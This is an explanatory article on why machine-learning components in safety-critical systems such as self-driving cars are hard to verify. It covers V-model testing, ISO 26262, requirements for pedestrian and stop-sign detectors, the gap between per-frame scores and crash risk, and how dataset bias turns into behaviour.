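# Why machine learning is hard to verify: uncertain behaviour, biased data and safety in self-driving cars

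## How safety software is normally verified, and what a learned component changes

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the software that runs brakes, aircraft controls, railway signals and infusion pumps. Engineers normally write a *specification* of what the software must do, build the software, and test it against the specification. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that the specification is what users and the public need. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats engineers' shorthand for these two checks, "Are we building the system right?" and "Are we building the right system?"

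Machine learning disrupts this routine. A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. Engineers collect pictures, people mark the pedestrians in them, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs mostly agree with the marks. Because nobody writes the rules for recognising a pedestrian, engineers have very little written down to verify the network against.

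Self-driving cars are the best-known case. A *driving system* is all the hardware and software that drives the car. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) divides it into perception, planning and control. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a description of the scene (a cyclist, thirty metres ahead, moving left). Planning picks a path and a speed. Control converts the plan into steering and braking. Learned components sit mainly in perception and planning, while control can use conventional algorithms. Some developers have instead used an "end-to-end" network, discussed in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands and so leaves no separate parts to check.

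The learned components run alongside a great deal of *conventional software*, whose rules people wrote from a specification. Arthur, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations of Automotive Software*, put it at roughly 100 million lines per vehicle by 2015. People still set the rules, although tools now generate much of that code from engineers' models.

### The V-model and ISO 26262

Car makers mostly organise development by the *V-model*, which *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025) traces to software projects at NASA. The name comes from a drawing. Down the left arm of the V, engineers break a system into smaller and smaller pieces. Up the right arm they put the pieces back together, testing at each level. Automatic emergency braking makes a convenient example, because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built such a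 system for pedestrians, called SMIRK, inside a driving simulator and published the paperwork. In outline, the steps are these:

1. Engineers list the hazards. SMIRK has two: the car misses a pedestrian, or it brakes hard for something that is not one ("ghost braking").
2. They turn the hazards into requirements. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
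3. They design the system, splitting it into units and writing down what each must do. One SMIRK unit computes the time to collision from the radar signal.
4. Programmers write the code for each unit.
5. Testers climb the other arm. They check each unit against its design, the joined units against the architecture, and the finished software against the requirements.

The links across the V, from each test to the document it checks, matter more than the order of the steps. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) matches each kind of test with a design document or a set of requirements on the left arm. These links let engineers trace a failed test to a requirement and from there to a hazard, and let reviewers see when a requirement has no test.

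To judge whether an output is right, a tester also needs a *test oracle*, a way to determine the correct output for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, note that without an automated oracle a human has to judge each result. A good specification makes this easy, since the tester can read the correct output from it.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code a set of tests has run. Statement coverage counts the statements the tests ran at least once, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that the tests reached. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition inside a decision changes the outcome on its own. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, says 100% coverage is the norm for safety-critical applications. A *regression test* is an old test that engineers run again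 after a change to check whether the change broke something that used to work.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, builds on the V-model. It was published in 2011 and revised in 2018, and part of a third edition was in draft in October 2026. Engineers applying it rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well a driver could prevent the harm. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe but almost impossible to control. Together, the ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and the requirements that address the hazard inherit that level.

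The level then sets how much work the developer must do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to coverage measures. Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles*, which covers software, grades its methods for each level as highly recommended, recommended or neither, and a developer may substitute another method by giving a written rationale. Salay and Czarnecki describe the underlying principle as the idea that enough rigour in development makes the remaining risk from software failure acceptable. The standard regulates how people develop the software without requiring them to measure how often it is wrong.

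ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, but not the nominal performance of those systems. A pedestrian detector that runs exactly as built and still misses someone has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind. Several researchers have since found that ISO 26262 fits neural networks poorly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) reviews this history.

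### How supervised training works

Most perception components come from *supervised training*. Engineers assemble a collection of examples, each with a label giving the right answer: for a pedestrian detector, images with a box around every person. They choose a network structure, which amounts to a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A *loss function* scores how far the network's output is from the label, and training is the search for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

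L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label, f the network and n the number of examples. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the image shows a pedestrian and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The algorithm, not an engineer, sets each parameter. It works out which small change to each one would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

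Because the loss is an average, an unusual pedestrian who appears in three images out of a million hardly affects it unless the engineers give those images more weight. That is tolerable in a photo album app, but in safety-critical systems, as Kuwajima and colleagues observe, the worst case matters more than the average.

A network can also memorise its examples, so engineers keep some out of training. They train on the *training set*, usually compare candidate models on a *validation set*, and evaluate the final model on a *test set*. (This "validation" is largely unrelated to validation in the V-model.) For safety-critical uses, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which developers generate a separate dataset for verification, never use it in training, and have independent testers verify the model.

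Testing on held-back data exposes memorisation but does much less to reveal gaps in the data collected. Developers usually gather one body of data and split it into training and test sets. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that the two sets therefore resemble each other, but developers either don't know how closely they match the data the component will receive in use or simply assume that the match is close. If all the images come from a sunny city, an excellent test score is no evidence that the component will work in snow.

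### A braking rule and a pedestrian detector

SMIRK contains both conventional and learned software. Its radar unit, which is conventional, estimates the time to collision by assuming that the car and the object keep their present motion. It alerts the rest of the system if the estimate is below four seconds. In the simplest case, with an object straight ahead, the estimate is the distance divided by the closing speed.

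A tester can write tests from that sentence alone. If an object is 60 metres away and the closing speed is 20 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds, so the unit must raise the alert. At 100 metres the time is five seconds, and it must not. At 80 metres the time is exactly four seconds, which tests whether the programmer wrote "at most" instead of "below". A closing speed of zero would cause a division by zero, and ISO 26262 gives checking the divisor as an example of defensive programming. Four or five tests exercise every branch of such a unit, and the specification supplies the right answer to each. If someone later edits the code, the same tests can run again in a fraction of a second.

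When the alert comes, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a trained detector, a version of the widely used YOLO network. The image has about 361,000 pixels. The detector also has requirements. For objects under four seconds away, it must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Its *miss rate*, the share of real pedestrians it fails to report, must not exceed 7% within 50 metres. It must also place each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. It must meet all these requirements whatever the person's size or appearance.

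Testers can measure these figures, but nearly all of them are proportions over a collection of images, so testers cannot use them to determine whether the detector should find a pedestrian in one particular image. Someone has to look at the image or, in a simulator, check whether the program placed a pedestrian there. Structural coverage also loses most of its meaning, because the network performs essentially the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image runs nearly all the code. Engineers can still run regression tests, but retraining can change the network's behaviour anywhere, including on cases they did not mean to change. Salay and colleagues add that training twice on the same data may produce two different networks.

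SMIRK is also a relatively easy case. Its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is designed to work, is a country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

Salay and colleagues argue that rules can only partly specify a category such as "pedestrian", because people understand it partly through examples. This difficulty is the reason for using machine learning. The training set cannot replace the missing specification. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set covers only its own members, and Salay and Czarnecki note that these are not guaranteed to represent the rest. A good fit to the training data does not verify the component either, because the training algorithm is designed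 to produce that fit.

### Two early inventories of the problem

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, were among the first to describe these difficulties systematically. They published *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* in 2018, and in a longer 2019 paper they identified four things that a learned component lacks.

- **Requirements specification.** The test data act as the requirement in practice, and developers usually obtain them by splitting whatever they have collected.
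- **Design specification.** The algorithm sets the parameters from data, because they are too numerous for engineers to specify by hand. Engineers can design the training data instead, but the authors knew of no accepted process for doing so.
- **Interpretability.** An engineer can read off every activation inside a network and still not understand why it gave its answer.
- **Robustness.** A change to an image too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one. Ordinary test data do not reveal this weakness, so testers have to look for it separately.

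Kuwajima and colleagues propose using data in place of the missing documents, by specifying the test set in advance as the requirement, including its mix of weather and times of day, and building the training set to meet it. They also took 366 elementary quantities from an international family of standards for software quality and judged whether each of the four gaps made each quantity impossible to measure properly. Of the 1,464 combinations, 20 were affected. None involved the quantities for security, but both quantities used to calculate "functional correctness" were affected. The standard defines functional correctness as one minus the number of incorrect functions divided by the number of functions considered. Without a specification, nobody can say exactly what the functions are, and with an unstable component, nobody can reliably count the incorrect ones. Which quantities were affected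 is more informative than the total, because the total rests on the researchers' own judgement and gives every quantity equal weight. They also attribute some of the difficulty to the openness of the road rather than to machine learning, a point still in dispute.

*Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) comes from the field of software testing and covers all kinds of AI systems. It lists eight challenges, several of which overlap with the four gaps.

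| Challenge | What makes it hard |
| --- | --- |
| Understandability and interpretability | People cannot read the trained model, so they struggle to trace a confirmed defect to its cause. |
| Lack of specifications and requirements | Training searches for the rules, and at the start nobody knows whether it will find adequate ones. |
| Test input generation | No test suite can exhaust the possible inputs (true of ordinary software as well), and choosing representative ones is an open problem. |
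| Test oracles | In use, the component meets inputs that nobody anticipated, with no expected output to compare. |
| Accuracy and correctness | The component works within a range of accuracy, so some wrong outputs are normal. |
| Non-functional properties | Robustness and speed need testing too, and researchers have rarely explored how. |
| Self-adaptation and self-learning | Some systems go on learning in use, so their behaviour can move away from what the testers saw. |
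| Changing environments | Data come from many sources of uneven quality, and testing in live use is dangerous where failures injure people. |

Felderer and Ramler also found that the two professions use the same words differently. To a software engineer, testing means running a system to reveal its defects. In machine learning, it means measuring a trained model's performance on data held back from training. "Regression" refers to a kind of repeated test in software engineering and a kind of statistical model in machine learning.

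Machine learning practitioners and software engineers disagree most sharply over the fifth challenge. Suppose a detector scores 99% on its test set. In machine learning that is usually a fine result, because a model seldom reaches 100% and each further gain is harder to achieve than the last. A software engineer sees a system that fails about one run in a hundred. Felderer and Ramler acknowledge that real software has defects too, but its engineers treat any departure from the expected output as a defect to fix. They look for the faulty line, correct it and run the tests again, which they can't do for the detector because its errors don't come from a faulty line.

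The score also doesn't show how the errors are spread over time. SMIRK's detector must handle at least ten images a second, and at ten images a second, 99% accuracy per image means one wrong image every ten seconds on average. Isolated errors may do no harm, because the next image corrects them, but if the detector misses the same person in image after image, the car does not brake. Borg and colleagues therefore added a requirement that in 99% of sequences of five images, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.

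All this leads to three quality problems. The first is uncertain behaviour, because engineers cannot say in advance what a learned component will do with an input nobody has tried. The second is biased data. Gaps and distortions in the collected data can affect the component's behaviour, and a test set taken from the same data will tend to hide them. The third is that safety is hard to demonstrate. A developer who has neither a complete specification nor a component free of known errors needs some other argument that the car is safe enough to drive.

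## Writing requirements for a component that learns from examples

Nobody can test a component against the requirement "detect pedestrians" without first deciding what counts as a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines one as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Readers can apply this definition because they already know what a person looks like, but a programmer would have to turn "person" into a condition on hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Breaking a person down into a head, a torso and limbs doesn't help, because those terms can't be programmed either. Everyday language also leaves edge cases open, such as a child standing on a scooter or someone waiting with one foot off the kerb.

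Rules still have some use. Salay and colleagues point out that if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, a simple check can discard any taller detection. The check removes some false alarms but cannot find a person the detector missed.

Engineers therefore write requirements that describe the conditions in which the component has to work and set targets for how often it must be right there.

### Describing the inputs

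The description usually starts from the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the usual definition, which includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. OpenODD, a machine-readable format for such descriptions, groups the conditions under scenery (road types and infrastructure), environment (weather and lighting) and dynamic objects (vehicles and people).

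*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD also offers two ways to treat conditions that engineers leave out of a domain definition. A restrictive definition excludes them, and a permissive one includes them. If snow is never mentioned, a car with a restrictive definition must not drive itself in snow, while a car with a permissive one must be able to. A restrictive definition is easier to defend for a learned component, because nobody can collect training images of everything the definition leaves out.

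Conditions such as rain reach a detector only as pixels. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British Standards Institution, Hawkins (2025) separates these conditions from the data in a worked example of a road-sign detector. The *semantic* input space is the outside world as the operational design domain describes it. The *syntactic* input space is the sensor data, with properties such as image size and resolution.

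*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the operating domain and the training data do not always cover the same conditions. Low sun on a wet road may fall inside a domain of "clear daytime weather" and still produce images unlike any in the training set. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the surrounding system responsible for ensuring that the component receives only the inputs its developers planned for. In Hawkins's design, a step before the detector can reject images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state.

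### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins's example shows how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The example starts with stop-sign requirements for the whole car and ends with requirements for single camera images.

The engineers first decide how many missed stop signs they can tolerate per 1,000 miles of driving. Hawkins gives no figure, so suppose they tolerate one and the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance. They then convert this limit into a maximum miss rate, which here is 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

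The third step is harder, because the detector judges frames rather than signs. As the car approaches, the camera takes many pictures of the same sign, and the software that decides when to brake can wait for several detections before it acts. Engineers also have to work out how far away the car must recognise the sign, from its top speed and its worst braking performance. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

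- The component must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.
- Where no stop sign exists, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, since a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway could otherwise make a car on the main carriageway brake.

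If errors in different frames are independent, a component that detects a sign in 95% of frames will easily detect 99.5% of signs. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, which gives about 57 frames at ten frames a second. The chance of missing the sign in all of them is 0.05⁵⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁵. Not every frame is useful, because a car braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop. That leaves 32 metres, or about 23 frames, in which to detect the sign. Under the same assumption, the chance of missing it in all 23 is still only about 10⁻³⁰.

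Now suppose that the errors are fully correlated, so that if graffiti or branches cause the detector to miss a sign in one frame, it misses that sign in every frame. A detector could then find nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. It would still score 95% if testers pooled all the frames. Over 1,000 miles, it would miss ten of the 200 signs, ten times as many as the engineers were willing to tolerate.

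The same per-frame figure could therefore mean that the component misses almost no signs or one in twenty. Real errors lie somewhere between these extremes, but the requirement does not specify where. Testers can remove some of this uncertainty by counting signs instead of frames, so that 57 pictures of one sign count as one trial, but they then need many more signs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) allows engineers to set a less strict requirement for a learned component when a conventional one backs it up. A map of known stop signs is a good backup because vandalism does not affect it.

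The false-detection requirement could mean either that the component must report no sign in at least 99% of frames without one, or that it must never report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence. On the first reading, a component that just meets the target could raise false alarms every ten seconds on average, and other software would have to filter them out.

Hawkins then combines all three requirements into one score, *mean average precision*. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. When developers lower the confidence threshold for reporting a sign, the detector finds more of the real signs, but its precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against the detection rate, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across the object classes. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps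 the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

The example requires a score of at least 0.90. A detector that finds 90% of the stop signs, places them well and raises no false alarms scores exactly 0.90 but fails the 95% requirement. Hawkins notes that engineers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, and this case shows that they cannot do so with the score alone.

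Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy target for their emergency braking system, SMIRK, from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then validated the target in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. This procedure can show that the target suits the system, but it does not derive the number from a tolerable rate of harm.

### Test data as the specification

A figure such as 95% also depends on which frames are in the test set. Kuwajima and colleagues propose using the test set as the requirement, which would settle the choice of frames at the start of a project. The customer and the supplier would agree on the share of each condition in the test set and on how well the component must perform in each one. Their example uses weather and time of day as the conditions.

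| Conditions | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The targets vary because the example gives priority to pedestrians on fine days and to vehicles on rainy nights. With a separate target for each cell, good results on fine days cannot make up for bad ones on rainy nights. The percentages only illustrate the format, since a car that mistakes one pedestrian in ten for a vehicle would be unacceptable. A detector would need another column, because the example has no entry for a pedestrian the component fails to detect.

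This proposal gives testers a document they can use to judge that a component has failed, which an arbitrary split of the collected data does not. However, Kuwajima and colleagues point out that the data a car meets in use tend to move away from the test data over time, so the agreed proportions gradually become outdated.

The number of cells, or combinations of attribute values, is a more immediate difficulty. Hawkins's example lists six attributes for road signs: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example requires samples of every viable combination, and its dataset covers 43 classes of sign, so there could be as many as 74,304 cells. The dataset has only about 52,000 images. Even one image per cell would prove little, because a tester needs 59 independent images without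 a miss to be 95% confident that a detector finds at least 95% of the signs in that cell. Testing stop signs alone to that standard would take about 100,000 images.

Testers can reduce the number of cases, for example by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. About twenty images are enough for Hawkins's six attributes, far fewer than full coverage needs, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when fog, glare and a damaged sign coincide. Conventional testing has the same difficulty, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges, and car makers have long used tree-shaped classifications of the inputs to choose their cases. Testers of conventional software can at least read the code to see which conditions interact, which isn't possible with a neural network.

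In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human vision as the standard for the component. If a change to an image does not affect people's ability to recognise what it shows, it should not affect the component's either. They showed about 2,000 people pictures altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and measured each change on a scale where 0 means no visible loss of quality. People's accuracy did not drop for frost up to 0.84 on this scale, so the component's accuracy must not drop in that range. The component should also give the same answer before and after the change, for frost up to 0.91.

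Computers can check both requirements automatically. When Hu and colleagues tried them on 13 image classifiers, they found weaknesses that existing methods had not detected. But the requirements are relative, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer for a car with and without frost passes the second requirement. The experiments also used single images, so they do not show how long an error lasts on the road.

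### Requirements that change with the component

In the V-model the requirements come first and the component has to meet them, but developers of learned components often find that the requirements change too. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed thirteen practitioners and three researchers about perception systems for cars. A team may retrain a model or fit a better sensor, which changes the component's behaviour, without updating the requirements document. Saeeda and Abraham call the resulting build-up of outdated and incomplete requirements "requirements debt". One machine learning engineer described the main requirement as making sure that any regression is justified by an improvement somewhere more important, whereas in conventional software a regression is a defect. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common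 the problem is, or whether it has led to accidents.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, turn this revision into a method. They start from a standard formula in requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R, which means that if the assumptions about the domain (D) hold and the machine meets its specification (S), the requirements (R) are satisfied. In a driving simulator, a search program varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of travel, looking for cases in which an automatic braking system failed. It found failures with small children, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. Engineers can respond to each failure by changing the machine (for example, by retraining it), making the requirement more precise, or narrowing the domain. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a case for narrowing the domain.

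The last option, excluding fog, means the requirements no longer cover the failure, but it protects pedestrians only if the car can tell when the fog is too thick and stop driving itself. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search finds every failure, since it covers only the attributes that somebody thought to include. There is also little evidence that methods of this kind work in industry. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls the field "emerging and immature".

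### From detector scores to crashes

Even a precise and current requirement does not establish how many people will be hurt if the component only just meets it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that published safety arguments included limits on crashes for the whole car and detection rates for its components, without showing how one led to the other. They tried to make this connection for a single hazard, a stopped car ahead.

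Their driving system travels at up to 40 km/h and has a laser-based detector that runs ten times a second. Software tracks each object and drops it only after the detector misses it in nine frames in a row. Simulation and a physical analysis showed that a collision can become unavoidable only if the car then fails to brake for about another half a second, or five frames. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the object in at least 14 out of at most 55 frames.

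On test images, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues raised these figures to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses per approach is then at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Crowded scenes account for most of the total risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because there were only 67 such images and the allowance for error was therefore large.

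The combined bound is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres with a stopped car at each, which makes the bound about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. This is a deliberately pessimistic limit, not a forecast, but it is far too loose to show that a car is safe.

The limit is also unreliable because it assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues say this is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to keep missing once it has missed them. Independence also depends on the cause of the error. Rain disturbs each frame separately, whereas an oddly reflective surface causes the same error repeatedly. If the detector always missed one stopped car in a thousand, those cars alone would add ten times the calculated risk. A miss rate per frame cannot reveal this problem,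 which is the same one the defaced stop sign posed.

Other researchers have changed the score so that dangerous errors count for more. Missing a car fifty metres behind that is driving away matters much less than missing a pedestrian in front, but both count equally in ordinary scores. In a motorway test in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the detector that found the fewest objects overall found the most objects that could have led to a collision. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) weight each object by how urgent and how severe a collision with it would be, then multiply the weight of the worst case by sixteen. The ranking is sensible, but they chose the factor of sixteen rather than deriving it from measured risk.

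*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares object detectors' scores with their collision rates in simulation. Mean average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, and so accounted for about half the variation between detectors. A score that also penalises boxes that are placed too far away or fail to cover the object as seen from the car had a correlation of 0.93. Liao and colleagues then trained a complete driving model to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who selected models by that score would have rejected the safer one.

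The collision rates in that second experiment can mislead because they come from comparing planned paths with recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a study of eight driving models, found no significant correlation between errors in the planned path on recordings and driving quality in a simulator that responds to the car. Safety-weighted scores can therefore help a developer choose between detectors, but they do not yet supply the tolerable number of failures per thousand miles from which Hawkins's chain of requirements starts.

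## How bias in a dataset becomes behaviour

A detector can meet its overall miss-rate target and still miss some people several times as often as others. The cause is often *dataset bias*, a systematic difference between the data used to build or test a component and the world or standard that data should represent. The term covers more than prejudice. Liu and He (2024) point out in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* that a collection of indoor furniture pictures has almost no social bias but is extremely unrepresentative of the world.

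Bias can enter a project at almost any stage. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow the process from data collection to use. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) lists the seven sources in their scheme, which range from existing stereotypes to test data that do not resemble the eventual users.

### From collection to use

Engineers first decide where and whom to record. Research on self-driving cars relies heavily on three datasets: KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. Researchers have published more than 600 real-world driving datasets since 2012, according to *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), but the same paper reports that these three cover only a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of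 street-scene datasets, found an average of 1.8 countries per dataset and very little rural driving. A few drivers can also supply much of a dataset that looks broad. In *BATON* (2026), a collection of everyday driving with driver assistance, five of the 150 drivers supplied 31% of the hours.

Labels are a second source of bias. If the people marking pedestrians skip anyone half hidden behind a parked car, the detector learns not to report such people. If the same labellers mark the test set, the detector is scored as correct when it misses these pedestrians and penalised for a false alarm when it reports one. Instruments can introduce similar errors. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, are not equally accurate across racial groups. A model trained on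 their readings inherits this difference in accuracy.

Sometimes the quantity that matters is missing from the data, so developers train on a *proxy*, a measurable substitute. Suresh and Guttag give the example of arrests as a proxy for crime. In American health care, a widely used algorithm helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. This care is meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the developers used cost as a proxy for need and trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost.

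Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated a selection without this difference in illness, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, probably in part because they had more difficulty getting it, so the algorithm rated them as less needy.

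Cost was a plausible choice because it is easy to measure and closely related to illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional validity check.

A component can also learn an undesirable pattern from accurate records of what people do. Human drivers show racial and gender bias when deciding whether to stop for pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on this decision and finds that they can reproduce the bias.

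Rare cases cause trouble even when the labels are right. Driving datasets contain very few near-misses or erratic manoeuvres, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) observes, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) adds children and people with disabilities to the list of what they lack. The overall error rate E is a sum of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size:

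E = Σ w_g e_g

Here w_g is group g's share of the examples and e_g is its error rate. Suppose 95% of the pedestrians in a dataset are adults and 5% are children, and the detector misses 5% of the adults and 25% of the children. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the detector misses one child in four.

The overall miss rate can even improve while the detector becomes more dangerous. If retraining lowers the miss rate for adults to 4% and raises it for children to 40%, the overall rate falls to 5.8%. The overall rate also depends on where the car drives. Outside a school, where half the pedestrians might be children, the original detector would miss 15% of all pedestrians.

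Finally, the world changes after engineers finish collecting data. This is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a component was built on and the data it receives in use. If a detector was trained before rental scooters became common, its training data contained few people riding them, and it may report high confidence even when it gets them wrong. Automated cars may contribute to the shift, because people can adapt their behaviour to them.

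### Why this differs from a coding bug

In each of these cases, the program has no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. The same training code would have produced a better detector from better data. Felderer and Ramler describe this as a shift of control from source code, which has established quality checks, to data.

A test set from the same source as the training data shares its gaps, and a network can score well on it by using the wrong cue. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), researchers cropped a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the top left corner of each photograph in a face dataset. The patches showed background rather than faces, yet a network trained on them identified the correct class far more often than chance. A high score on the full photographs would therefore be weak evidence that a network had learned to recognise faces.

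Driving data have a similar weakness. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) examines networks that build a road map from a car's sensor data. Standard training and evaluation sets for this task overlap geographically, so a network can score well by memorizing places. Researchers have proposed splits that separate the locations, but the study finds that roads in different places can still be similar enough in shape to inflate the score.

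Testing a model on data from somewhere else is more demanding. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The case shows how long poor performance can go unnoticed when doctors see alerts one patient at a time, though these figures do not establish that biased data caused the errors.

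### Telling datasets apart

If every image collection were a fair sample of the same visual world, it would be hard to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by training a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections. On new images, it identified the right collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

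Differences in subject matter explain part of the result, since some collections contained street scenes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, the classifier still identified the correct collection 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros also measured how well classifiers worked on images from other datasets. Classifiers trained to recognise images containing cars had an average precision of 53.4% on new images from their own collection and 27.5% on images from the other five. The drop was 73% for one collection and only 7% for another, so training on some datasets prepared classifiers much better for unfamiliar images. Torralba and Efros attribute the drops to which images people select, how photographers frame them, how labellers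 name things, and which "negative" examples show the classifier what a car is not. They also explain that nobody can measure a dataset's bias directly, because that would require comparing it with the visual world, which would itself have to be represented by another dataset.

Liu and He repeated the experiment with modern neural networks and much larger collections, gathered from the internet with variety in mind. Given a million training images from each of three collections, a network identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33.3%, and twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection. The network could memorise which training image belonged to which set, but it did no better than chance on new images.

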